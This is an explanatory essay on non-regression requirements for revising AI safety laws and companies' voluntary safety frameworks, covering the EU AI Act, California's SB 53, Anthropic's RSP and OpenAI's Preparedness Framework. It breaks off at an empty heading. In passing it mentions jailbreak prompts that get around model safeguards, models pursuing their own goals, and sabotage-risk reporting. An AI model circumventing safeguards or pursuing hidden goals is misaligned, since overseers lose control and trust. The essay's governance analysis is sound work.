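# Non-regression requirements for revising AI safety rules and voluntary commitments

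## What a non-regression requirement is

A non-regression requirement obliges anyone revising a safety rule to show that the new version protects people at least as well as the old one. The idea predates AI policy. Lawyers know it best from environmental law, where it forbids states to weaken existing protections. In *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, Mitchell and Munro trace its use in investment treaties to the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992 and count more than 150 states that have since accepted such a clause in at least one treaty.

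The same question now arises for AI. The European Union has amended its AI Act before all of the Act's rules apply, and AI companies keep rewriting their voluntary safety frameworks, the documents that state how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and has used version 3.0 since February 2026.

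The baseline for judging a revision is the earlier version of the rule, or the protection that version gave. A weakening revision removes, narrows, delays or adds conditions to an existing safety requirement, even if it also adds something else. Such a revision can still leave people as safe as before. For example, a company that drops one test and adopts a better one has made a weakening revision, and a non-regression requirement would require it to prove that the change doesn't reduce anyone's protection.

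### A scale of rules about revision

Rules about revision range from loose to strict. The loosest is free revision, where the author may change the text at any time without having to justify the change to anyone. Some company frameworks come close to this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found language on updating in all of them. But the passage from Naver, a South Korean technology company, amounts to a promise to keep up with changing circumstances.

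The next step is a notice requirement, under which the author can change anything but must publish the change. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP required the company to post the new text before it took effect and record the differences in a change log. A reader of the log learns what has changed, but not necessarily why.

Under a duty of published reasons, whoever changes a rule or commitment must also explain why. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 statute on the most capable AI models, requires a large developer to publish any material modification of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither provision sets a standard for the reasons, so a developer could in principle write that a safeguard had become too expensive. US agencies ordinarily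 face a stricter version of the duty, called reasoned explanation. They must give good reasons for changing a rule, and courts can review those reasons, but an agency need not show that the new rule is as protective as the old one.

A non-regression requirement, in the strict sense, demands proof that a revised rule gives at least as much protection as the one it replaces. The best-known American example is the no-less-protection standard of the Mine Act, 30 U.S.C. § 811(a)(9), which bars a new mine safety standard from reducing the protection that miners already have. The EU's AI Act contains a small requirement of this kind for its list of high-risk uses. The European Commission may remove a use from the list only if the systems concerned no longer pose significant risks and the deletion "does not decrease the overall level of protection" (*Article 7*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's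 online copy). This condition binds the Commission when it edits the list, but not the Parliament and the Council when they amend the Act itself.

The strictest version is a freeze, under which no proof would justify weakening a rule. InforMEA's *Non-Regression and Progression*, a glossary entry on an environmental law portal, comes near to this by placing protective norms among legal rules that nobody may revoke. The entry draws on the French jurist Michel Prieur, the principle's main advocate, but his own position is milder. His 2012 article *Non-regression in environmental law* asks whether environmental law should belong among the "eternal" rules, but he says he does not want to freeze it. In his view, a state may relax a rule when doing so does not reduce protection, for example by lifting the ban on a pollutant once someone has demonstrated that it is harmless, or by taking a species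 off the protected list once it is no longer endangered.

Some legal systems also allow a real loss of protection if the legislature has a strong enough reason, an exception that the scale alone does not capture. In Hungary, the legislature may weaken environmental protection only if this is strictly necessary to enforce a competing human right or a constitutional objective, and is proportionate to that aim (Sulyok 2023). A plain requirement of equal protection has no such exception, which Mitchell and Munro regard as a shortcoming of the clauses in trade and investment treaties.

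### Four choices in the design

Anyone drafting a non-regression requirement has to answer four questions, and requirements with nearly the same wording can work very differently depending on the answers.

The **baseline** for a non-regression requirement could be the text of the old rule, the result the rule was meant to achieve, or the result it actually produced. The choice can determine whether a change counts as a regression. For example, Australia's renewable energy target for 2020 was set both as 20 per cent of electricity and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. The second figure rested on a demand forecast that proved too high, and the legislature later cut it to 33,000. Mitchell and Munro point out that the cut is a regression if the baseline is the number of gigawatt-hours, but not if it is the percentage.

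The same ambiguity also appears in AI law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act. The Act had required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. According to the amending regulation's recitals, companies must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. The recitals also refer to easing compliance without reducing the protection that the Act's provisions "seek to achieve". The change is a weakening if the baseline is the wording of the old duty, but lawmakers can argue that nothing has been lost if the baseline is the protection sought. The EU code of practice uses a different baseline. It asks companies to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", which measures a framework against current practice in the field, not against its previous version.

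One can compare the old and new versions provision by provision, or compare their net effects by judging the total safety gained and lost. The Digital Omnibus softened the literacy duty, but it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The literacy provision fails a provision-by-provision test whatever else the regulation contains, but the new ban may well outweigh it in a net-effects comparison. Comparing net effects is fairer to an author who has found a better approach, though it also lets an author justify a real loss with a doubtful gain.

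A drafter may require a revision to preserve both the protection given by each duty and the protection given by the rules as a whole. For example, when other EU product law already covers an AI system, the European Union now lets the Commission limit individual duties under the AI Act, but only if the other law gives protection equivalent to the particular duty and the Act's overall protection does not fall.

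Under most investment treaties, the complainant bears the burden of proof and must show both that a state weakened an environmental law and that it did so to encourage investment. Human rights law puts the burden on the state. Mitchell and Munro quote a UN expert's report under which a state that deliberately takes a step backwards must prove that it first considered all the alternatives carefully. Prieur wants the proof even earlier, in a special chapter of the impact study that accompanies a draft law, supported by indicators of the state of the environment. Who bears the burden matters most when nobody can measure the protection at stake, because the side that has to prove its case will then usually lose.

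The consequence of failing a non-regression requirement depends on its legal source. A US court may annul the new rule (vacatur) or leave it in force while the agency corrects its reasoning (remand without vacatur). Some treaties entitle a foreign investor to compensation, and recent US trade agreements permit economic countermeasures, while under most EU agreements a panel issues non-binding findings. A company that cannot prove its new framework is as protective as the old one faces no automatic consequence. A statute, contract or undertaking would have to provide one.

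### The AI texts that could be subject to it

A non-regression requirement could most obviously apply to statutes (the AI Act, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois). It could also apply below the level of statute, to delegated rules, which an authority such as the Commission adopts under statutory powers, and to codes of practice, which detail how companies can meet a statutory duty. Finally, it could apply to companies' own safety frameworks and joint pledges.

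These layers overlap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine bills, codes and proposals through June 2026 and finds that all nine ask developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. Because the developer largely decides what the framework contains, it can change part of what the law requires of it by revising the document, without a vote by legislators.

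The most important joint pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

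The commitments' own rule on revision requires only published reasons. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", and if they do, the signatories will make this public and give their reasons. The clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. A signatory that changes how it plans to keep that promise is therefore committed to explaining the change publicly, but not to showing that the new approach is as safe as the old one.

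### How a safety framework works

A typical framework has three parts. The capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. The required safeguard is the protection that must be in place once a model reaches the threshold. The third part is the consequence if the safeguard is missing, usually that the company halts deployment, development, or both.

For example, one threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Company staff would test a model for this ability. If the model had it, Anthropic would need stronger security to keep outsiders from stealing the model and stronger controls on use to keep customers from misusing it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework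 has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not in place. Not every framework contains one. METR found measures against misuse of deployed models in all twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Some developers qualify their promises with a competitor clause, which lets them lower their safeguards when rivals go ahead without comparable ones.

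A revision can weaken any of the three parts. The company may raise the threshold so that fewer models reach it, loosen the required safeguards, or attach conditions to the halt. Magic, a developer of coding models, has a policy that allows it to raise a threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models pose no significant catastrophic risk, subject to approval by its board and advice from outside experts. This is close to Prieur's case of the pollutant that turns out to be harmless, except that the company itself judges whether the evidence is good enough.

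### Baselines with and without a measure

Checking whether a revision weakens a rule is much easier when the old rule contains a quantity. If a regulator raises a smelter's limit from 100 to 120 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of exhaust gas, everyone can see that the new limit is weaker, and by how much. Suppose instead that an AI developer promises to keep risk "acceptable" by having an outside laboratory test each model before release, and later replaces this with monthly tests by its own staff after release. The promise to keep risk "acceptable" hasn't changed, but whether people are as safe as before depends on how many dangers each arrangement would catch, and the developer's framework gives no figure for either.

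The second case is the usual one for AI. METR notes that there is no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Some policies do include numbers. Magic's, for instance, requires a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill. If the company raised this to 70 per cent, the change would be as obvious as the smelter's. But the threshold only determines when the duty begins, not how much protection the evaluations give, so even a framework with a numerical trigger may have no measurable baseline for the protection that a non-regression requirement is meant to preserve.

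### The positions in dispute

There are three views on how freely AI safety laws and frameworks should be revised. The first is that whoever revises one should have to prove that the new version protects as well as the old one. The second is that rule-writers should stay free to lower a requirement, because early rules may be mistaken and a company that cannot retreat from a promise may promise less. The third is a middle course that would require only published reasons. The disagreement is partly factual, about what AI companies' revisions have changed so far and how courts have applied non-regression requirements in other fields. It is also about whether anyone can compare different kinds of safeguards without a measured baseline, and who could enforce the result against a company that wrote the rule itself.

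## The case for requiring proof of equal protection

The argument for a non-regression requirement is that a company has the strongest reason to rewrite a safety promise just when the promise starts to affect what it does. If a promise costs nothing to keep, the company would probably act the same way without it. The promise changes the company's conduct only when keeping it means delaying a product or paying for better security. If the company can then rewrite it freely, outsiders have no assurance beyond the company's present good intentions.

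A promise is worth having only if it can't be revised merely because it has become inconvenient. A non-regression requirement prevents such revisions, but a duty to publish reasons doesn't, because the published reason can be inconvenience.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher uses Anthropic, which dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, as an example. Her organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies "can and will easily" discard such policies once they become inconvenient. They argued that training runs cost billions and that the investors and computing providers who fund them won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns, so even a company that began with safety in mind comes under pressure to maximise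 profit.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" that the company faced under that policy to find its models incapable of anything dangerous, because the opposite finding could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. His account supports the premise that temptation is greatest when a promise is binding. But a company that cannot weaken its rule can still get around a non-regression requirement by being lenient in deciding whether the rule applies. The requirement would therefore give little assurance unless someone outside the company could check those decisions.

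### Changes at the last minute

If the temptation to weaken a rule comes late, the revision may come late too. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards eight days before announcing that it had put the standard into effect, though it called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, his thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, that safety policies aren't supposed to work that way.

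Owen Cotton-Barratt, another contributor to the forum, tried to make the case for the other side. He argued that when a risk is poorly understood in advance, a company may learn more as the decision approaches and rationally conclude that a lower bar is enough. One would therefore expect some late reductions even from companies with unbiased judgement.

Greenblatt replied on 26 May 2025. He argued that a large part of the point of a safety policy is to let people comment on it in advance and press for a better one. If a company changes the policy at the last minute, others may not have time to understand the change and respond. He wanted a norm against substantially weakening a policy just as the company is applying it. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes make such a change, but thought people should by default regard it as somewhat bad, particularly if the company gives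 no satisfactory explanation.

This conclusion is weaker than a non-regression requirement. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies specify a period for public comment before a change takes effect, which would address the complaint about time without requiring proof of equal protection. The argument supports the stricter requirement only indirectly, because a company that has to prove equivalence must gather its evidence before it revises, which gives outsiders something to examine besides the new wording.

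### Who should have to prove it

The same exchange contains a good argument for placing the burden of proof on the company. Cotton-Barratt conceded that outsiders struggle to tell a fair judgement from a biased one, because either can lower the bar shortly before a launch. He considered this a major reason to prefer alternatives to voluntary policies.

A developer that relaxes a safeguard saves money or releases its model sooner, while other people bear much of the added risk. The developer also holds most of the evidence about how well the safeguard worked. If outsiders had to prove that a revision was harmful, many harmful revisions would stay in force, because the people with a reason to object would lack that evidence. The developer should therefore have to prove that the revision is harmless.

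Greenblatt's attempt to assess the May 2025 change shows how little an outsider can establish. He could not find out how many employees it covered, what had prompted it, or why Anthropic believed it had complied with its policy throughout. He added that this kind of criticism takes him a lot of time, so he had left other concerns about AI companies undiscussed.

The premise about information is stronger for some facts than for others. Anthropic knows how many of its employees can access a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would want to copy, but it doesn't necessarily know how likely any of those employees is to steal them. When neither side knows, the case for putting the burden on the developer depends on judging that keeping a useless safeguard is better than losing a necessary one. That judgement is easier to defend for catastrophic risks than for minor ones.

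### Small reductions that add up

A series of small revisions can do as much damage as one large one. If a company revises its framework five times, and each revision removes 5 per cent of the remaining protection, the last version provides only about 77 per cent of the original protection. A reviewer who compares each version with the one before, and lets small losses pass, will never see a loss of more than 5 per cent. Small revisions therefore need testing as well as large ones.

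In this invented example, if reviewers can't detect differences as small as 5 per cent, all five revisions will pass as equal to the version before, and the loss will occur anyway. The drafter can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to compare every revision with the most protective earlier version instead of the latest one.

An exemption for minor changes would reopen the gap, because the company usually decides which changes to call minor. *Silent Revision* (2026) reviews every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and what each developer said about its revisions. It examines whether commitments tend to weaken over time and whether weakening changes are harder to see than strengthening ones. It argues that outsiders can audit a framework only if they can follow its revisions, and that the public record makes this difficult in systematic ways.

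Reductions can also spread from one company to another. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. A requirement that applied to every developer would remove that excuse. GovAI viewed the update more favourably after reading it more closely, partly because it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company won't keep.

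### Reliance on the old text

A company publishes a safety commitment so that other people will believe it. If people act on the commitment and the company then withdraws it, they are worse off for having trusted the company. On this argument, a company that has gained from their trust owes them either the old protection or an equally good one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) invited such trust. Its summary describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Lawmakers, among others, built on company frameworks. According to Gallagher, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all give legal weight to such frameworks while leaving most of their substance to the companies. If legislators had expected these frameworks to weaken, they might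 have written more of the substance themselves.

The difficulty is that Anthropic had warned readers its policy could change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 revision, Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He admits that readers could easily think Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably ("binding ourselves to the mast"). But anyone who had read the whole policy had little reason to treat it as permanent.

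Reliance may also justify requiring only advance notice of a change, rather than proof of equal protection. Legislators and business customers who get enough notice can respond by amending a law or choosing another supplier. Notice does little for members of the public who are harmed when someone misuses a model, because they have no such option. But most members of the public never read the policy and didn't rely on it. The arguments about credibility and burden better support their claim to the protection itself.

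### Equal protection in the AI Act

The AI Act's non-regression requirement for removing uses from the high-risk list has a counterpart for the exceptions to that list. Under Article 6, a system intended for a use listed in Annex III counts as high-risk and must meet strict requirements, unless it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only "a narrow procedural task". The Commission may add or modify conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems intended for listed uses pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if it has such evidence that the deletion is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection.

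Article 6(8) limits both powers. Any amendment to the conditions "shall not decrease the overall level of protection" that the AI Act itself provides for health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 7(3) sets a similar limit on removing uses from the list, but that limit refers to protection "under Union law" as a whole, so the Commission could argue that another EU law makes up for the removal.

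Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that both provisions survived the Digital Omnibus with their wording intact. Either the Parliament or the Council can also block one of these amendments by objecting within three months, or revoke the Commission's power to make them.

Because neither clause binds the Parliament and the Council, they were able to amend the Act in July 2026 through the same procedure they had used to pass it. They postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. If an AI system rejects someone's job application in early 2027, that person will therefore lack protections that the original timetable would have provided.

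Some effects of the delay will last beyond the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. By moving the starting date, the legislature gave companies another 16 months to bring exempt systems to market for the uses in Annex III.

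The European Union justified the delay in the amending regulation's recitals by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs. These may be good reasons, but they don't prove that people are equally safe in the meantime. One could try to prove this by arguing that companies would have complied badly without standards, so the delay reduces protection less than it seems to, but the legislature didn't have to make that case. The delay also appears to cover Articles 6(8) and 7(3) and the powers they limit, since they are all in one of the postponed sections.

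A non-regression requirement can bind a legislature only if it comes from a higher source of law, such as a constitution or a treaty. Similarly, a developer that writes such a requirement into its own framework can delete it in the next revision unless a law, a contract or some other outside obligation prevents this.

### Does the requirement lock in mistakes?

The obvious objection to a non-regression requirement is that it only lets rules become stricter. Early rules for a new technology will contain mistakes, which the requirement would make permanent.

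Supporters of the requirement reply that it fixes the level of protection and leaves the means open. If a test required by a framework turns out to reveal nothing about whether a model is dangerous, the company may drop it, because doing so reduces nobody's protection. The company may also exchange one safeguard for another that works as well, as regulators have done in mines. If the baseline is the risk that people face, it can even relax its controls when new evidence shows that it had overestimated the danger. This answers much of Cotton-Barratt's defence of late reductions, because a company that has learned something should be able to show others what it learned.

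The reply fails when the mistake is the level of protection itself. An early rule may require a safeguard that reduces risk only slightly and at great expense. Removing it would leave people a little less safe, so a strict requirement forbids the change even if almost everyone would welcome it. An exception for strong competing interests, like the one in Hungarian law, would solve this problem, but it would also restore some of companies' or legislators' discretion to weaken rules.

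The reply also depends on someone being able to tell when two different safeguards protect people equally. Without figures on how well most AI safeguards work, a company could fail to prove equal protection even if its new approach is better, and the requirement would then work much like a freeze.

### Proposals for AI

Some recent AI proposals offer a different remedy for the problem that a non-regression requirement addresses. Gallagher says the gaps in current law include the lack of any "barrier to weakening commitments when they become inconvenient". She wants an outside body to write the standards, modeled on American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, under which governments would define the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical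 methods.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also calls for outside rules, in the form of an enforceable federal framework. According to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it. ARI also objects that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately.

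An outside standard requires someone to decide how much protection is enough. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a critic of prescriptive rules, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A non-regression requirement avoids this decision by using the company's own earlier framework as the baseline, but it preserves weak frameworks as well as strong ones. For example, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that Gallagher describes as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A non-regression requirement covering only that document would have left Anthropic free to drop the pause commitment, which was in the RSP.

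## The case for leaving authors free to lower a requirement

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, wants people to judge a revision by whether the new policy is better, and he objects to treating any loosening as suspect from the start. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect. He would like future revisions to meet some resistance, but less than that one did.

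Karnofsky's view depends partly on what he thinks safety frameworks are for. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, and says the main hope was that a company that had publicly linked a dangerous ability to a safeguard would hurry to build the safeguard, if only to avoid embarrassment. Frameworks would also let companies try out practices that regulators might later require. He says making one company stop while others carried on was never a core goal, so he thinks Anthropic lost little by giving up the pause commitment. GovAI notes that some critics think the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

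### Early requirements were guesses

Anthropic wrote its first requirements before any company had worked under such a policy, and it later decided that some were mistakes. In October 2024 the company extended its original three-month interval for testing models to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The company also dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger thresholds, because its tests could not support such a precise figure.

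Both changes weakened the text but may have made people safer. Under a non-regression requirement, Anthropic would have had to prove that thorough tests at longer intervals catch at least as many dangers as hurried tests at shorter ones. This is plausible, but the changelog contains no figures to prove it. Anthropic also stood to benefit from that conclusion, since it had recently finished a round of tests three days late.

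Karnofsky thinks some requirements also directed effort towards the wrong work. The RSP's security standard led Anthropic to focus on stopping thieves from copying model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected ordinary security improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

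The old policy's next tier caused more trouble. People generally understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost to a halt. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He concludes that a requirement motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

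However, it is hard to know in advance what is achievable. Karnofsky's best example of a successful requirement is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. He doubts that the company would have built such strong defences against chemical and biological misuse without something very like the RSP. But Anthropic did not know it could reach this target until it had done so. A company free to lower its requirements might have lowered this one too when the work was going badly.

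Version 3.0 introduced public goals that Anthropic expects to be able to meet. One was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October. This is mild evidence that achievable goals can still motivate a company, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

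### The pressure not to find danger

Karnofsky felt pressure at Anthropic not to find its models dangerous, and he sees that pressure as a reason to lower the requirements that caused it. The pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a company can then defend concluding that the risk is either low or high, and he expects the evidence to stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to assess risk more honestly if admitting danger has milder consequences for them.

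Anthropic's decisions in early 2026 give this argument some support. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold in the old policy for AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, so it was willing to meet a requirement that involved only writing a report without settling whether the requirement applied.

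OpenAI's conduct is evidence against this. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to avoid the label. But in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. A threshold with burdensome consequences therefore doesn't always stop a company from declaring that a model has reached it. However, OpenAI had some control over how burdensome the halt would be, because it writes the standard for ending it.

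Even if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, Anthropic could reduce it without lowering the requirement by letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it experimental. Anthropic wants reviewers with no ties to the company, but many of its employees have friends in the small AI safety field or may donate to the nonprofits that could do the reviewing.

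### Why one company might not stop alone

Competition is the main reason Anthropic gives for its 2026 rewrite. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

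Semafor reported that one Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky doesn't think AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer mutual restraint but each gains by breaking it. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He expects that, in the current political climate, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

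He can imagine future circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he has little confidence that anyone could describe them precisely enough in advance to write a good commitment.

### How competitor clauses work

A competitor clause builds this argument into the policy. It describes what a rival would have to do to release the developer from a promised safeguard, and sets any conditions the developer must meet before lowering it. Under METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies, a developer could continue only after exhausting other ways to prevent the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and would have to tell its employees, board and the state that its work was no longer safe.

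According to GovAI, Anthropic's first clause, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. The second version of the policy let Anthropic do so if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, even if that developer was not malicious and catastrophe was not imminent. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

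Since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic has instead started from a lower level of commitment and promised to do more if its competitors' position allows it. The details in version 3.4, in force since July 2026, depend on what the policy calls a highly capable model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

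If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for containment, it must match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary. One careless competitor is therefore enough to remove both duties to delay. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

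The policy does attach conditions to using the danger from rivals as a reason to proceed. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little, it must publish a report explaining its reasoning. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of proceeding, and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report.

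OpenAI's clause of April 2025 looks more like Anthropic's older ones, but with firmer conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The clause still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

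Under the same framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The conditions in the competitor clause don't apply to this judgement, so OpenAI could accept weaker protection for a particular release without saying that it had lowered its requirements.

This text may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI still linked readers to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

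### Does competition justify less protection?

A company that cites competition to justify lowering a requirement could be conceding that the change reduces protection but arguing that pausing would be too great a burden. Or it could be denying any loss of protection, because a pause that lets careless rivals take the lead makes nobody safer. Anthropic makes the second argument when it says that pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

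That argument is compatible with a non-regression requirement if the baseline is the total risk that people face. To prove it, the company would need to estimate how quickly rivals would catch up, how much less careful they are, and how much safer people become when a careful developer leads. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information about competitors even to tell whether its own competitor commitments apply. The company would probably have to keep the pause commitment if it bore the burden of proof, while its critics would probably fail to restore the commitment if the burden were theirs.

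OpenAI's clause contains a comparative risk test of this kind, although OpenAI applies it to itself. The baseline is the world after the rival has acted, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a rival's system creates 10 units of risk, and OpenAI's model adds 1 unit with full safeguards or 2 with reduced ones. Reducing the safeguards raises the total from 11 to 12, an increase of about 9 per cent that OpenAI might not consider meaningful. Yet the risk from its own model has doubled, and if ten developers did the same, the extra risk would equal the rival's 10 units. The duty to stay more protective than the rival would not prevent this, since each developer would still be far safer than the rival.

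A company that argues for continuing also has to count the harm that continuing does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices by attracting staff and customers who care about safety. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to lead encourages its rivals to race too, which isn't worthwhile if the leader's own safety standards are inadequate. To prove that its revised rule gives equal protection, a leading company would have to subtract this effect from whatever good it does.

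Karnofsky's position does conflict with a strict non-regression requirement where he defends a real loss of protection. He wants the most risk reduction for a given cost to the business, so he would drop expensive, marginal safeguards that such a requirement preserves. He thinks this is better for safety in the long run, because staff tend to follow the letter of an unreasonable requirement and ignore its purpose, and because unreasonable requirements turn people against safety policies in general.

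Events in late 2026 cast some doubt on the claim that no company can slow down alone. Around the time Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that slowing down alone was impossible without regulation, according to Semafor. By November, OpenAI had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, which Amodei described as costly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company did this shortly after its stock market debut, when it was under pressure to satisfy investors.

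These delays lasted weeks or months, whereas Karnofsky was worried about a pause of several years. The two companies also slowed down at about the same time, so the delays didn't test what happens when only one stops. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, although he now argues for slowing down. The delays show that a leading company, at least, can manage a short pause. They also support Karnofsky's argument, because Anthropic delayed its work after dropping its pause commitment.

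### Three options for the pause commitment

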